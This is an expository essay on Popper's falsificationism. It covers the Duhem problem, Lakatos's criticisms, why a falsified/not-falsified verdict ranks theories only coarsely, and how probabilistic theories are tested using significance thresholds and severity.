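# Falsification and Graded Confirmation: Can Theories Be Ranked by Predictive Success?

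## What did Popper mean by falsifiability?

Falsificationism is the view in the philosophy of science that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it, however much favourable evidence there is. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who developed the view, held that scientists learn by proposing bold theories and trying hard to refute them. The standard text is his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the English version of a book published in Vienna in 1934.

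Many people know Popper's view in a short form, in which a test either falsifies a theory or doesn't. But scientists often also want to know which of two theories that survived their tests has the better record, or which of two that failed came closer. Popper, his successors, and people working on probability and forecast scoring proposed finer ways of grading theories. Whether these improve on the two-way verdict depends partly on what that verdict involves, and Popper's account of it is more careful than the short form.

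### White swans and black swans

Popper started from the problem of induction, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Observation reports concern particular things, such as a white swan on a pond, while scientific laws concern all things of a kind. However many white swans someone has seen, the next one may be black, so it does not follow that all swans are white. A general principle could license the step from observed swans to all swans, but it would not be a truth of logic, so it would need support from experience. That support would itself be inductive and would need a further principle, and so on without end. Popper thought that appealing to probability did not help, because someone who claims only that the evidence makes the law probable still needs a principle for assigning the probability, and the same regress starts again.

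Refutation escapes this problem. One black swan contradicts "all swans are white", and the inference is ordinary deductive logic, of the form that logicians call *modus tollens*:

1. If all swans are white, then the swan on this pond is white.
2. The swan on this pond is not white.
3. Therefore, not all swans are white.

If a theory T implies a prediction P, and P is false, then T is false. But if P is true, T may still be false, because false theories can also imply true predictions. Popper built on this asymmetry. Reports of particular observations can contradict a universal law but can never entail one.

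The asymmetry comes from the logical form of laws, and it is reversed for other kinds of statement. One sighting would verify "unicorns exist", but no number of failed searches would refute it, since a unicorn might always exist somewhere else.

### Falsifiability is a property, falsification a verdict

Popper used the asymmetry to solve what he called the problem of demarcation, which is how to tell empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, had proposed that a statement is meaningful only if people could in principle verify it. Popper objected that this would exclude the laws of nature as well as metaphysics, because nobody can verify a law. He instead required a scientific theory to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation report would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable,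 but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no observation could contradict it.

Popper proposed falsifiability as a convention for using the word "science", to be judged by how fruitful it proved, not as a test of meaning. Unfalsifiable ideas can be meaningful, and some have helped science advance. Popper's example was speculative atomism, the ancient idea that matter consists of atoms, which people held long before anyone could test it.

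The contrast between Einstein and the psychoanalysts impressed Popper as a young man. General relativity and Newtonian physics gave different predictions for how far the sun's gravity shifts the apparent positions of stars near it in the sky, so Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during the 1919 eclipse was bound to contradict at least one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts Popper's example for psychoanalysis, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save it. A follower of Freud could explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation (the redirection of an impulse into something admirable). Popper complained that Freud's theory was not detailed enough to rule out either act beforehand.

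Popper's exact definition uses what he called basic statements, which report particular observable events. A theory is falsifiable if it divides all conceivable basic statements, true or false, into two non-empty groups: those that contradict the theory, which he called its potential falsifiers, and those compatible with it. The theory implies that its potential falsifiers are false and implies nothing about the rest. A theory that excludes more basic statements therefore gives us more information about the world.

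Falsifiability is a matter of logic, so a theory can be falsifiable even if nobody has made any observations, and even if it is true. Falsification is the verdict that an accepted observation report contradicts the theory. Popper added that a few stray reports are not enough, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit. Scientists should count a theory as falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, which means that they have proposed and tested a low-level hypothesis describing the effect. For "all ravens are black", such a hypothesis could be that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo, which anyone can go and check.

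Popper's example of a report that failed this condition came from the physicist Dayton Miller, who repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment at Mount Wilson between 1921 and 1926. The original experiment had looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. Miller got a positive result, which threatened relativity. Later experimenters could not reproduce his result, and physicists attributed it to an error they had still not identified when Popper was writing.

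### Who decides that the swan is black?

A basic statement has the form "there is a so-and-so at such a place and time". Popper had a good reason for this restriction. "All swans are white" implies the conditional "if there is a swan on this pond, it is white", but it does not imply that there is a swan anywhere. A pond with no swans satisfies the conditional. If such conditionals counted as test results, every place without swans would support "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" equally. A report that can refute something therefore has to state that an object exists, for example a black swan on this pond.

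Popper held that scientists never know for certain that such a report is true. Seeing a black swan may cause someone to accept the report, but he argued that only statements can justify statements, and an experience is not a statement. A basic statement cannot be justified by experience, he wrote, "no more than by thumping the table". Any basic statement can also be tested. Someone could ask whether the bird was really a swan or whether it had been dyed, and the answers would rely on further basic statements, with no natural stopping point. In practice, investigators stop at reports that are easy to check and on which they agree, and they resume testing if somebody raises a doubt.

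Popper compared this to a jury, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes at length. The jurors follow rules to reach a verdict about what happened, and the court acts on it. But the verdict is not true merely because the jurors reached it, and a higher court can overturn it.

Popper accepted the awkward consequence that decisions settle the fate of theories. *Modus tollens* lets us infer from a false prediction that the theory is false, but it adds no certainty, so the conclusion "not all swans are white" is exactly as secure as the report of the black swan. Popper still saw a large difference between his view and that of the conventionalists, philosophers who held that scientists adopt the laws of nature by agreement. In his view, scientists adopt only particular reports by agreement, and those reports can contradict a law that everyone would have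 liked to keep.

### The Duhem problem

There is a second gap between logic and verdict. The swan example hides it because the law is so simple. Newton's laws alone do not tell an astronomer where to find Uranus tonight. The prediction also needs the masses and positions of the sun and planets, the assumption that no other body is pulling on Uranus, and some theory of how telescopes work. With A standing for all these auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation, the argument is:

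1. If T and A are both true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore, T and A are not both true.

This is the Duhem problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who made the point in 1906. The failed prediction shows that the theory and the assumptions in A can't all be true, but not which of them is false. If A consists of four separate assumptions, there are 32 ways for the theory and the assumptions to be true or false. The failed prediction eliminates only the case in which all five are true. The theory is true in 15 of the remaining 31 cases.

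Two cases show how little the logic helps. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. They kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, and worked out where that planet had to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's closest point to the sun was also shifting in a way that Newton's laws and the known planets did not explain. This time astronomers found no unknown body that could account for the shift, and the eventual solution was to replace Newton's theory with Einstein's. The two cases had the same logical structure before anyone knew the outcome.

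Popper acknowledged that *modus tollens* falsifies the whole system, and that often only the investigator's "scientific instinct" suggests which part to change. He added the rule that scientists may rescue a theory with a new auxiliary hypothesis only if this makes the whole system more testable than before. The hypothesis that Neptune existed meets this rule, since observers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Popper's own example of a bad rescue was the proposal by the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies contract, which explained the null result of the Michelson-Morley experiment. He wrote that it had no falsifiable consequences, but after a correction by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum he conceded that it was testable, only less so than special relativity.

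Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, pushed the difficulty further with an invented story in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. A small planet leaves its calculated path. A Newtonian physicist suggests that a second planet is disturbing it, and astronomers spend three years building a telescope big enough to see it. They find nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet. They send up a satellite, which finds no cloud, and the physicist suggests that a magnetic field upset its instruments. A success at any stage would have been considered a triumph for Newton's theory, but no failure is counted against it. Lakatos asked what observation would make a Newtonian give up Newton's theory, just as Popper had asked what clinical result would make a psychoanalyst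 give up psychoanalysis. The physicist doesn't seem to be cheating, since the suggestions about the planet and the dust were testable and astronomers tested both. Popper's rule excludes lazy excuses, but it doesn't specify when scientists should stop blaming the auxiliary hypotheses.

### Whose view is naive falsificationism?

Lakatos also distinguished the positions that people had been calling "falsificationism". Dogmatic falsificationism treats theories as fallible and facts as certain. On this view, observation proves some statements true, and those statements disprove theories once and for all. Lakatos thought this hopeless. Galileo's report of mountains on the moon, for example, depended on his telescope and on an optical theory that his opponents disputed, so the clash was between two sets of theories rather than between a theory and bare fact.

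Naive methodological falsificationists accept that observation reports are fallible, but they decide to treat some reports, and the theories behind the instruments, as settled for the purposes of a test. They then treat a falsification as final and drop the theory. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, found two faults with this position. It confuses refutation with rejection, when scientists may have good reason to go on using a refuted theory until they have a better one. It also assumes that a single theory can be tested against the facts in isolation. Suppose radio astronomers at Jodrell Bank, an observatory in England, report satellites moving around a distant radio star in a way that contradicts the best theory of gravity. If one takes radio optics for granted, the result refutes the theory of gravity, but one could instead take the theory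 of gravity for granted and conclude that radio optics is refuted.

Apart from the question of how certain the facts are, both versions share the idea that theories are judged one at a time and that the only empirical verdict on a theory is falsified or not falsified. From here on, "naive falsificationism" refers to this shared idea.

Popper himself was no dogmatic falsificationist, having written that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". Lakatos called the dogmatic Popper an imaginary author and blamed him on the philosophers A. J. Ayer and Ernest Nagel and the biologist Peter Medawar. It is less clear whether Popper held the methodological version. Lakatos thought that he did in places, and one passage does treat a well-tested falsification as final. But the same book describes the typical falsifying experiment as a contest between two theories, and it advises scientists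 to prefer the theory that has best held its own against its competitors under the severest tests. It also has a graded notion, corroboration, for how well a theory has stood up so far. Lakatos found a better position mixed in with the naive one and called it "sophisticated falsificationism", which compares theories with each other. Popper objected to being divided up like this, protesting "I am not a Trinity", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). "Naive" is therefore better used to name a simplified view that many people hold than to describe Popper.

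### Four terms from probability

Popper refused to grade theories by how probable they are. Many who wanted finer grades used probability, and their work relies on four terms.

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases in which B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

If a lake has 100 birds, of which 30 are swans and 27 are white swans, then the probability that a bird picked at random is white, given that it is a swan, is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9.

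Suppose an ornithologist is weighing two theories about the swans of some region and is sure that one of them is right. Under H1, 90 per cent of the swans are white, and under H2, 60 per cent are. Based on earlier surveys, the ornithologist gives H1 a prior probability, meaning its probability before the new data, of 0.25 and H2 a prior of 0.75. The ornithologist then picks a swan at random, and it is white. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, so H1 has a likelihood of 0.9 and H2 a likelihood of 0.6. By Bayes's theorem, a theory's posterior probability, which takes the new data into account, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all the theories.

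P(H1 | white) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.225 / 0.675 = 1/3

The observation was more probable under H1 than under H2, so H1 has risen from 1/4 to 1/3 and H2 has fallen from 3/4 to 2/3. H2 is still the more probable theory because it started with a much higher probability. The likelihood, P(white | H1), is 0.9, while the posterior, P(H1 | white), is 1/3. The two are easy to confuse because they contain the same two terms.

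## Why does a verdict of falsified or not falsified yield only two classes?

Naive falsificationism ranks theories very coarsely because its only verdicts are "falsified" and "not falsified". This would be true even if scientists agreed on which observation reports to accept and which auxiliary assumptions to trust, so that nobody disputed any falsification.

### The argument

The verdict works like a mathematical function, V. Its inputs are a theory T and the accepted evidence E, which here includes the agreed auxiliary assumptions. Its output is one of two values:

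V(T, E) = "falsified" if E contradicts T, and "not falsified" if it does not.

The argument has three steps:

1. V has only two values, so it sorts any collection of theories into at most two classes.
2. Two theories with the same value are tied. Nothing in the verdict favours either of them, however much they differ in other ways.
3. In any group of three or more theories, at least two have the same value, so the verdict never fully ranks the group.

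Ten rival theories make 45 pairs. The verdict separates the most pairs when the evidence contradicts five of the theories. It then separates each of those five from each of the five survivors, which makes 25 pairs, and leaves the other 20 tied. If the evidence contradicts only one theory, the verdict separates 9 pairs and leaves 36 tied. In general, if the evidence contradicts k of n theories, the verdict separates k(n − k) pairs, which for a large group is never much more than half of all pairs.

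These ties would be harmless if the theories in each class were equally good, but often they are not.

### Three wrong models of the Earth

The best-known example of ties among refuted theories comes from *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989), an essay by the science writer Isaac Asimov. A student of English literature had written to him that people in every century thought they understood the universe and were wrong, so modern knowledge must be wrong too. Asimov answered by asking how wrong they had been.

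People have at different times thought that the Earth was flat, a sphere, or an oblate spheroid (a sphere slightly flattened at the poles). The accepted evidence now contradicts all three models. Around 350 BC, Aristotle listed observations that a flat Earth could not reasonably explain, such as ships disappearing over the horizon hull first. In the eighteenth century, measurements of the Earth's curvature showed that it bulges at the equator. After 1958, the orbit of the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator than north of it.

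Asimov compared models of the Earth's shape by how far the surface drops away from a straight line over one mile. The drop is zero on a flat Earth, about 8 inches everywhere on a sphere of the right size, and from 7.973 to 8.027 inches on the oblate spheroid. The flat model is therefore wrong by about 8 inches and the spherical model by at most about 0.027 inches, roughly 300 times less. The oblate model is wrong by millionths of an inch, which is thousands of times less than the spherical model's error.

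The drop is only a few inches over a short distance, but it grows with the square of the distance. A flat surface that touched the Earth at one point would be nearly 80 kilometres above sea level 1,000 kilometres away. A sphere with the Earth's average radius is off by at most about 14 kilometres, at the poles. For the oblate model, the National Geodetic Survey's *USGG2012 GEOID12B technical information* puts the surface that best matches mean sea level between 52.53 metres below the model and 3.47 metres above it in the region around the conterminous United States.

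V gives all three models the same value. Asimov told the student that anyone who thought calling the Earth spherical was just as wrong as calling it flat had a view "wronger than both of them put together".

Asimov's ranking depends on which quantity is compared. The flat model is nearly right about curvature over a mile, but it also implies that the Earth either goes on for ever or has an edge, which is far from right. A general measure of closeness to the truth, or verisimilitude, is hard to find. But in this case, anyone who wants to draw a map or sail across an ocean has a good reason to prefer one refuted model to another.

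### Theories that nobody has refuted

A well-tested theory can also tie with an untested one. Galileo's law for a ball rolling down a smooth slope states that the distance it travels from rest is proportional to the square of the time. Physicists have tested the law for four centuries. Suppose somebody conjectured this morning that balls made of a newly invented alloy roll at constant speed. This conflicts with Galileo's law, but nobody has rolled a ball made of the alloy, so no accepted observation report contradicts the conjecture. Galileo's law and the alloy conjecture therefore both have the value "not falsified".

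In the blog post *How Popper Went Wrong on Confirmation*, Callahan compares two historical claims. One is that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in deliberate defiance of the Roman Senate, and the other is that King Arthur took a dozen wives to improve relations with neighbouring kingdoms. There is abundant evidence for the first, while nobody is sure that Arthur existed. Callahan complains that a follower of Popper could say only that neither claim has been falsified.

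A commenter who defended Popper replied that these were claims about particular events rather than universal laws, and that the evidence seemed to have falsified Arthur's existence anyway. The alloy conjecture avoids both objections. The commenter also argued that falsification has to be all or nothing, because by the law of excluded middle a theory is either falsified or not. That is correct, and it is why the verdict gives only two classes. But we can still report other things about a theory, such as the size of its errors or the number of tests it has passed.

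Climate scientists report more than whether a hypothesis has been falsified, a practice that the philosopher of science John Norton describes in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, grades its findings on two scales, one with five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, and one with ten levels of likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent). In 2021 the panel called it virtually certain that the upper ocean had warmed since the 1970s, but only "very likely" (90 to 100 per cent) that greenhouse gases were the main driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979. V gives both findings the value "not falsified", along with any climate hypothesis that nobody has tested yet. Governments deciding how to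 act on a prediction need to know more than that nobody has refuted it, although the panel's use of grades does not prove that the grades are accurate.

### The rigged rival

The alloy conjecture at least makes a claim of its own. It is also possible to build a theory that copies all the successes of another theory and then departs from it. Suppose that an experimenter has measured how far a ball has rolled after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and in suitable units the distances are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. Galileo's law fits perfectly, with distance d and time t related by d = t². So does this law, whatever number someone chooses for k:

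d = t² + k × t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)

At each of the five measured times one of the factors is zero, so the extra term disappears. Tomorrow the experimenter will measure the distance after 5 seconds for the first time. Galileo's law predicts 25. In the rigged law the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so the prediction is 25 + 120k. With k = 0.5 the predicted distance is 85, and with k = −0.125 it is 10. Some choice of k gives any prediction we like. More measurements don't remove the problem, because we can always add another factor for each new time.

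A central objection to Popper in Salmon's *Rational Prediction* (1981) is that infinitely many generalisations are still compatible with the evidence after we exclude those that observation has refuted. Someone free to choose any of them, Salmon wrote, "could predict anything whatever".

Popper himself wrote, in section 82 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that a theory does not earn a positive degree of corroboration merely because it has not yet been falsified, because "nothing is easier" than to construct any number of theoretical systems that are compatible with a given set of accepted basic statements. He also asked how testable the theory was and how severe its tests had been. The two-class argument is therefore an objection to naive falsificationism, not to Popper's full view. Some critics acknowledge this. In *Why I am not a Popperian*, the physicist Ted Bunn complains of "all-or-nothing-ness"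 but admits that he has never read Popper and is criticizing the Popper most scientists imagine.

However, appealing to tests does not immediately deal with the rigged law. The most famous rigged theory comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before the chosen time. Norton points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that philosophers knew long before Goodman that a past pattern can continue in many ways.

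*Goodman's grue emeralds and the "new riddle of induction"* (2014), a post on a website devoted to critical rationalism (Popper's name for his own philosophy), suggests in reply that somebody who had to choose now could prefer "green", because people have tested it and have never tested "grue". This goes beyond the verdict by considering the history of testing, but it overlooks that every emerald found to be green was a test of both theories, and both passed. Nobody has yet tested either theory on the emeralds about which they disagree.

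Galileo's law and the rigged law fit the five measurements equally well and have equal likelihoods, so fit to the data cannot rank one above the other. Any reason to prefer Galileo's law before tomorrow's measurement must come from something else, such as its simplicity or a higher prior probability. The rigged law is therefore a problem for many graded accounts as well as for the two-valued verdict.

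### Would a third class help?

Adding a third value, "unfalsifiable", gives three classes, but the three models of the Earth are still tied with each other, and so are Galileo's law, the alloy conjecture and the rigged law. The new class consists of theories that were "not falsified" under V, and we can identify them by their logical form before anyone has made an observation.

The third class also has awkward boundaries. Norton, developing a point by the philosopher Carl Hempel, notes that a falsifiable statement can have an unfalsifiable negation. For example, "All electrons are spin one half" is falsifiable, but its negation, "There are electrons that are not spin one half", is as unfalsifiable as "unicorns exist". Bunn finds it silly that "there is no life on other planets" should count as scientific and "there is life on other planets" should not.

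Weakening a statement can have the same effect. To explain the shift in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had proposed a planet called Vulcan, with a particular mass and orbit, which they failed to find. Their proposal implied a weaker claim, that Newton's theory could account for Mercury's motion in some way, and no failed search refutes that. Popper accepted that pure existence claims are unfalsifiable, and he was mainly concerned with whole theories, so these examples do not show that he contradicted himself. But they make "unfalsifiable" a poor grade for individual hypotheses, since a scientist can move a hypothesis in or out of the class by rewording the question.

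### Does it help that verdicts change?

As the accepted evidence grows, a theory that was unrefuted last year may be refuted today. There are only two classes at any one date, but perhaps the dates themselves could be used to rank theories. Popper generally treated a well-tested falsification as final, so a theory's verdict would normally change at most once. Its history would then consist of the date it was proposed and, if it failed, the date it failed.

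The Earth models show why survival time is a bad way to rank theories. The flat model lasted from the earliest civilisations to the time of Aristotle, and the spherical model lasted about two thousand years after that. Newton argued for the oblate model in the late seventeenth century, and the satellite evidence against it came less than 300 years later. Ranking the models by survival time would put the oblate model last, although it is the most accurate of the three. How long a theory survives depends partly on how good people's instruments are and how hard people look for errors. An error of 8 inches in a mile was difficult to detect in the ancient world, while a satellite could reveal an error of millionths of an inch.

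### Many verdicts instead of one

A falsificationist can give a better reply by asking whether the Earth is a sphere to within some tolerance, rather than exactly a sphere, and then varying the tolerance. The table applies this to Asimov's figures for the drop over one mile.

| Tolerance, in inches | Flat | Sphere | Oblate spheroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not falsified | not falsified | not falsified |
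| 1 | falsified | not falsified | not falsified |
| 0.01 | falsified | falsified | not falsified |
| 0.0000001 | falsified | falsified | falsified |

Each row has at most two classes, but together the rows put the models in the right order. The smallest tolerance at which a model survives is the size of its largest error. Two-valued verdicts can therefore produce a ranking, but this takes a series of verdicts on weaker and weaker versions of each theory, rather than a single verdict on each. A falsificationist who does this is measuring the size of errors, which is a graded measure of performance.

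### Ranking theories by what they forbid

Theories can also be ranked without any new data. "All swans are white" forbids everything that "all European swans are white" forbids, and it also forbids non-white swans on other continents. It therefore has more content and can be refuted in more ways. Popper based his degrees of testability on such comparisons.

A ranking by content is finer than two classes, but it does not depend on how well the theories have performed. When Europeans found black swans in Australia, the discovery refuted "all swans are white" but not "all European swans are white". The refuted statement still ranks higher by content because it covers more swans.

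Many pairs of theories also can't be compared in this way, because each forbids something the other allows. Galileo's law forbids a distance of 85 after 5 seconds, while the rigged law with k = 0.5 forbids a distance of 25, so this comparison leaves them tied.

### When two classes are enough

Sometimes nobody needs a finer ranking. Salmon tells a story about a physicist on an aeroplane waiting to take off, who asked a boy with a helium balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would move towards the back. The physicist said it would move forward, and a sceptical stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The balloon moved forward, and the physicist won the bet.

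The balloon refuted the law that all objects free to move will move towards the back of the cabin when the plane accelerates. If the question is whether that law holds without exception, "falsified" is a sufficient answer. The test involves only one law, and its result is a direction rather than a quantity, so small measurement errors do not matter. The test is also easy to repeat. The verdict is less useful to someone deciding where to put a heavy suitcase, because the refuted law still gives the right answer for suitcases.

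One balloon moving forward contradicts the law partly because the law allows no exceptions. If the law had predicted only that an object will probably move towards the back, the balloon would not have contradicted it.

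## What happens when a theory states only probabilities?

Many scientific theories, unlike the law about the balloon, state only probabilities. Genetics gives the probability that a child inherits a certain gene, and nuclear physics gives the probability that an atom decays within the next hour. A simple example is the theory that a certain coin lands heads with probability 0.5 on every toss, whatever happened on the other tosses. Suppose somebody tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets 540 heads. Many people would start to doubt the theory, but it is hard to say whether the result refutes it or how strongly it counts against it.

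### Why no run of tosses contradicts the theory

If the coin is fair, every particular sequence of 1,000 heads and tails, including all heads, has the same probability, 1/2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. Because this probability isn't zero, every sequence is possible under the theory, and no report of 1,000 tosses contradicts it. The same is true of the theory that the probability of heads is 0.55, or 0.999, or any other number strictly between 0 and 1. Even 1,000 heads in a row would not falsify any of these theories.

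Tossing the coin for longer does not help falsify the theory. Popper pointed out that even repeated long runs of heads would together form one longer sequence, which again has a probability above zero. The theory even makes it practically certain that 1,000 heads in a row will turn up if somebody tosses long enough. Popper thought the theory does imply that heads and tails will both turn up eventually. But it sets no time limit, so this prediction is as unfalsifiable as "unicorns exist".

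Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method". Physicists use probability hypotheses as empirical claims and sometimes reject them, but by his criterion these hypotheses were not empirical. He also saw that they were easy to abuse. Someone could claim that all particles move at random and that, given enough time, they will happen to move for a while as if the law of gravity were true. Popper called such explanations metaphysical because they could account for any regularity.

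Briggs (2018) argues in *On Probability Leakage* that an event can falsify a model only if the model implies that the event is impossible, and that calling an event "practically impossible" doesn't change this. He notes that a continuous distribution, such as the bell-shaped normal curve, gives every exact value a probability of zero, so any measurement would falsify it. This standard doesn't help anyone choose between such theories, because no result could falsify a theory about the coin, while measuring one person's height would falsify a model that uses a normal curve for heights.

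### Popper's rule about extreme improbabilities

Popper solved the problem with a decision rather than a proof. He proposed that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. Scientists who follow this rule neglect extreme improbabilities, which makes their probability hypotheses falsifiable. Without the rule, Popper held, such hypotheses are metaphysical, and evidence cannot corroborate them either, because any report could count as support for a theory that is compatible with all of them.

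The rule allows for improbable events. All the molecules in a small volume of gas might by chance move into one half of it for a moment. Popper accepted this, but he argued that a physicist who saw it happen could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out a mistake. He required effects in general to be reproducible, and Dayton Miller's result did not meet that requirement. So one run of 1,000 tosses with 540 heads would not be enough to falsify the theory that the coin is fair, but getting about 540 heads in every such run would falsify it, because the deviation would be reproducible.

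This leaves open how small a probability scientists may neglect. Popper thought that the exact figure hardly matters when the number of events is large enough. In 10 billion tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a 1 in 20 chance of differing from 0.5 by more than about 0.00001, and a 1 in a million chance of differing by more than about 0.000025. If nobody can measure such small differences, cut-offs of 1 in 20 and 1 in a million lead to the same verdict. In 1,000 tosses, however, these cut-offs are about 31 and 77 heads away from 500, so with 540 heads the verdict depends on which one scientists choose. Popper's argument works for the pressure of a gas, which depends on an enormous number of molecules, but not for this coin. In a later note he conceded that outside such extreme cases "very subtle statistical methods have to be used".

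### Which improbable results count?

We can't test a probabilistic theory by rejecting it whenever something very improbable happens. If the theory says that a coin is fair, every possible sequence of 1,000 tosses has a probability of only 1/2^1000, so we would reject the theory whatever happened. Popper concluded that a full record of the tosses is useless for testing the theory, and that the test needs a summary such as the number of heads. But even the most probable number of heads, exactly 500, has a probability of only about 2.5 per cent.

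One remedy is Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In its modern form, the principle is that an event of very small probability will not happen if somebody has singled it out in advance. A person can single out such an event by announcing before the tosses that a result of 540 or more heads, or 460 or fewer, would count against the theory, but not by copying down the sequence afterwards.

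In 1843, Cournot complained about statisticians who compared the ratio of boys to girls among newborn children by season, birth order, whether the parents were married, and in other ways (Shafer, 2026, *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*). Their readers could not see how many comparisons they had made, so they could not judge whether a remarkable difference was due to chance. For example, if someone tosses 20 fair coins 1,000 times each, there is about a 22 per cent chance that at least one coin will land heads at least 540 times or at most 460 times. Someone who sees only that coin's result could wrongly conclude that the coin is biased.

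In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a more exact falsifying rule, which Popper welcomed in a note to a later edition of his book. In outline, Gillies divided the possible values of a summary, such as the number of heads, into a central region and an outer region. The outer region must have a small total probability, and every value in it must be much less probable than the most probable value. A result in the outer region falsifies the hypothesis. Because of the second condition, the rule can't be applied to exact sequences, which are all equally probable.

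If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, the probability of getting a result at least 40 heads away from 500 is about 0.012, and 540 heads is about 4 per cent as probable as 500 heads. People who use the rule still have to decide whether these figures are small enough. They also have to choose which summary of the tosses to test, because a coin that landed heads 500 times in a row and then tails 500 times in a row would pass a test based on the number of heads.

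### Where should the threshold be?

A p-value is the probability, if the theory is true, of a result at least as far from the expected result as the one that occurred. For 1000 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 500, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from 500, is √(1000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8. A result of 540 is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations from 500, which gives a p-value of about 0.012, counting deviations in either direction. This result refutes the theory if the threshold is 0.05, but not if it is 0.01.

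For three centuries, writers on probability have disagreed about the threshold. The table gives some of the values that Shafer collected and a more recent proposal. The last column gives the smallest number of heads above 500 that would refute the theory at each threshold.

| Writer | Threshold | Heads needed in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Bernoulli, 1713 | 0.01 | 542 |
| Joseph Fourier, 1826 | 0.00005 | 565 |
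| Siméon-Denis Poisson, 1837 | 0.0047 | 546 |
| Cournot, 1843 | 0.00005 | 565 |
| Ronald Fisher, 1925 | 0.05 | 532 |
| Benjamin and colleagues, 2017 | 0.005 | 545 |

Only Fisher's threshold makes 540 heads a refutation. Several of these writers did not treat their own figure as binding. Bernoulli also mentioned 0.001 and suggested that magistrates should set the level. Poisson mentioned much stricter limits in theory but relaxed them in his examples. Fisher's 1925 manual made 0.05 familiar to research workers, but *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) points out that Fisher warned against prescribing any particular threshold.

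A stricter threshold makes false theories harder to refute as well as true ones. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson called the refutation of a true hypothesis a type I error and the failure to refute a false one a type II error. Suppose that the coin's real probability of heads is 0.55. In 1,000 tosses, a tester with a threshold of 0.05 will fail to refute the theory that the probability is 0.5 about 12 per cent of the time. The failure rate rises to 36 per cent with a threshold of 0.005 and to 82 per cent with Cournot's. Benjamin and colleagues recommended 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, partly because results below that level in psychology and experimental economics had replicated about twice as often as weaker ones. Machete objects that they did not work out how many real effects researchers would miss.

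These error rates also depend on how false the theory is. If the real probability of heads is 0.52, even a tester with a threshold of 0.05 will miss the error about 77 per cent of the time. So calculating the chance of missing an error requires specifying how large the error is.

Some statisticians want to drop the threshold and report only the p-value, which is a graded measure. But a p-value depends on both the size of a deviation and the number of observations. If someone tossed a coin a million times and got 501,250 heads, the p-value would again be about 0.012. Yet the share of heads would be 0.50125 instead of 0.54, and the theory that the coin is fair would be very nearly right.

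A tiny p-value also does not show which assumption is at fault, so the Duhem problem affects probabilistic theories as much as any others. Laplace combined the available measurements of Jupiter's mass and said one could bet a million to one that the true value lay within certain limits. A few years after his death, the astronomer George Airy showed that it lay well outside them. Something was wrong with Laplace's data, model or calculations, and no choice of threshold would have corrected it.

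### How severe was the test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, holds that evidence warrants a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, one it probably would have failed if it were false in a specified way. Her example is the claim that she has gained at least four pounds. Her scales correctly weigh objects of known weight, so they very probably would not have shown such a gain if she had not gained that much. This probability describes how well the weighing procedure detects errors, not how likely the claim is to be true.

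For example, one claim about the coin is that its probability of heads is more than 0.52. If the claim is only just false, the probability is exactly 0.52, and 1,000 tosses will give about 520 heads on average. The chance of fewer than 540 heads, a result that would have agreed less well with the claim, is then about 0.89. This chance would be higher if the real probability were lower still, so 0.89 is the lowest it can be if the claim is false, and this minimum is the severity with which the claim has passed.

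| Claim: the probability of heads is more than | Severity, given 540 heads |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 |

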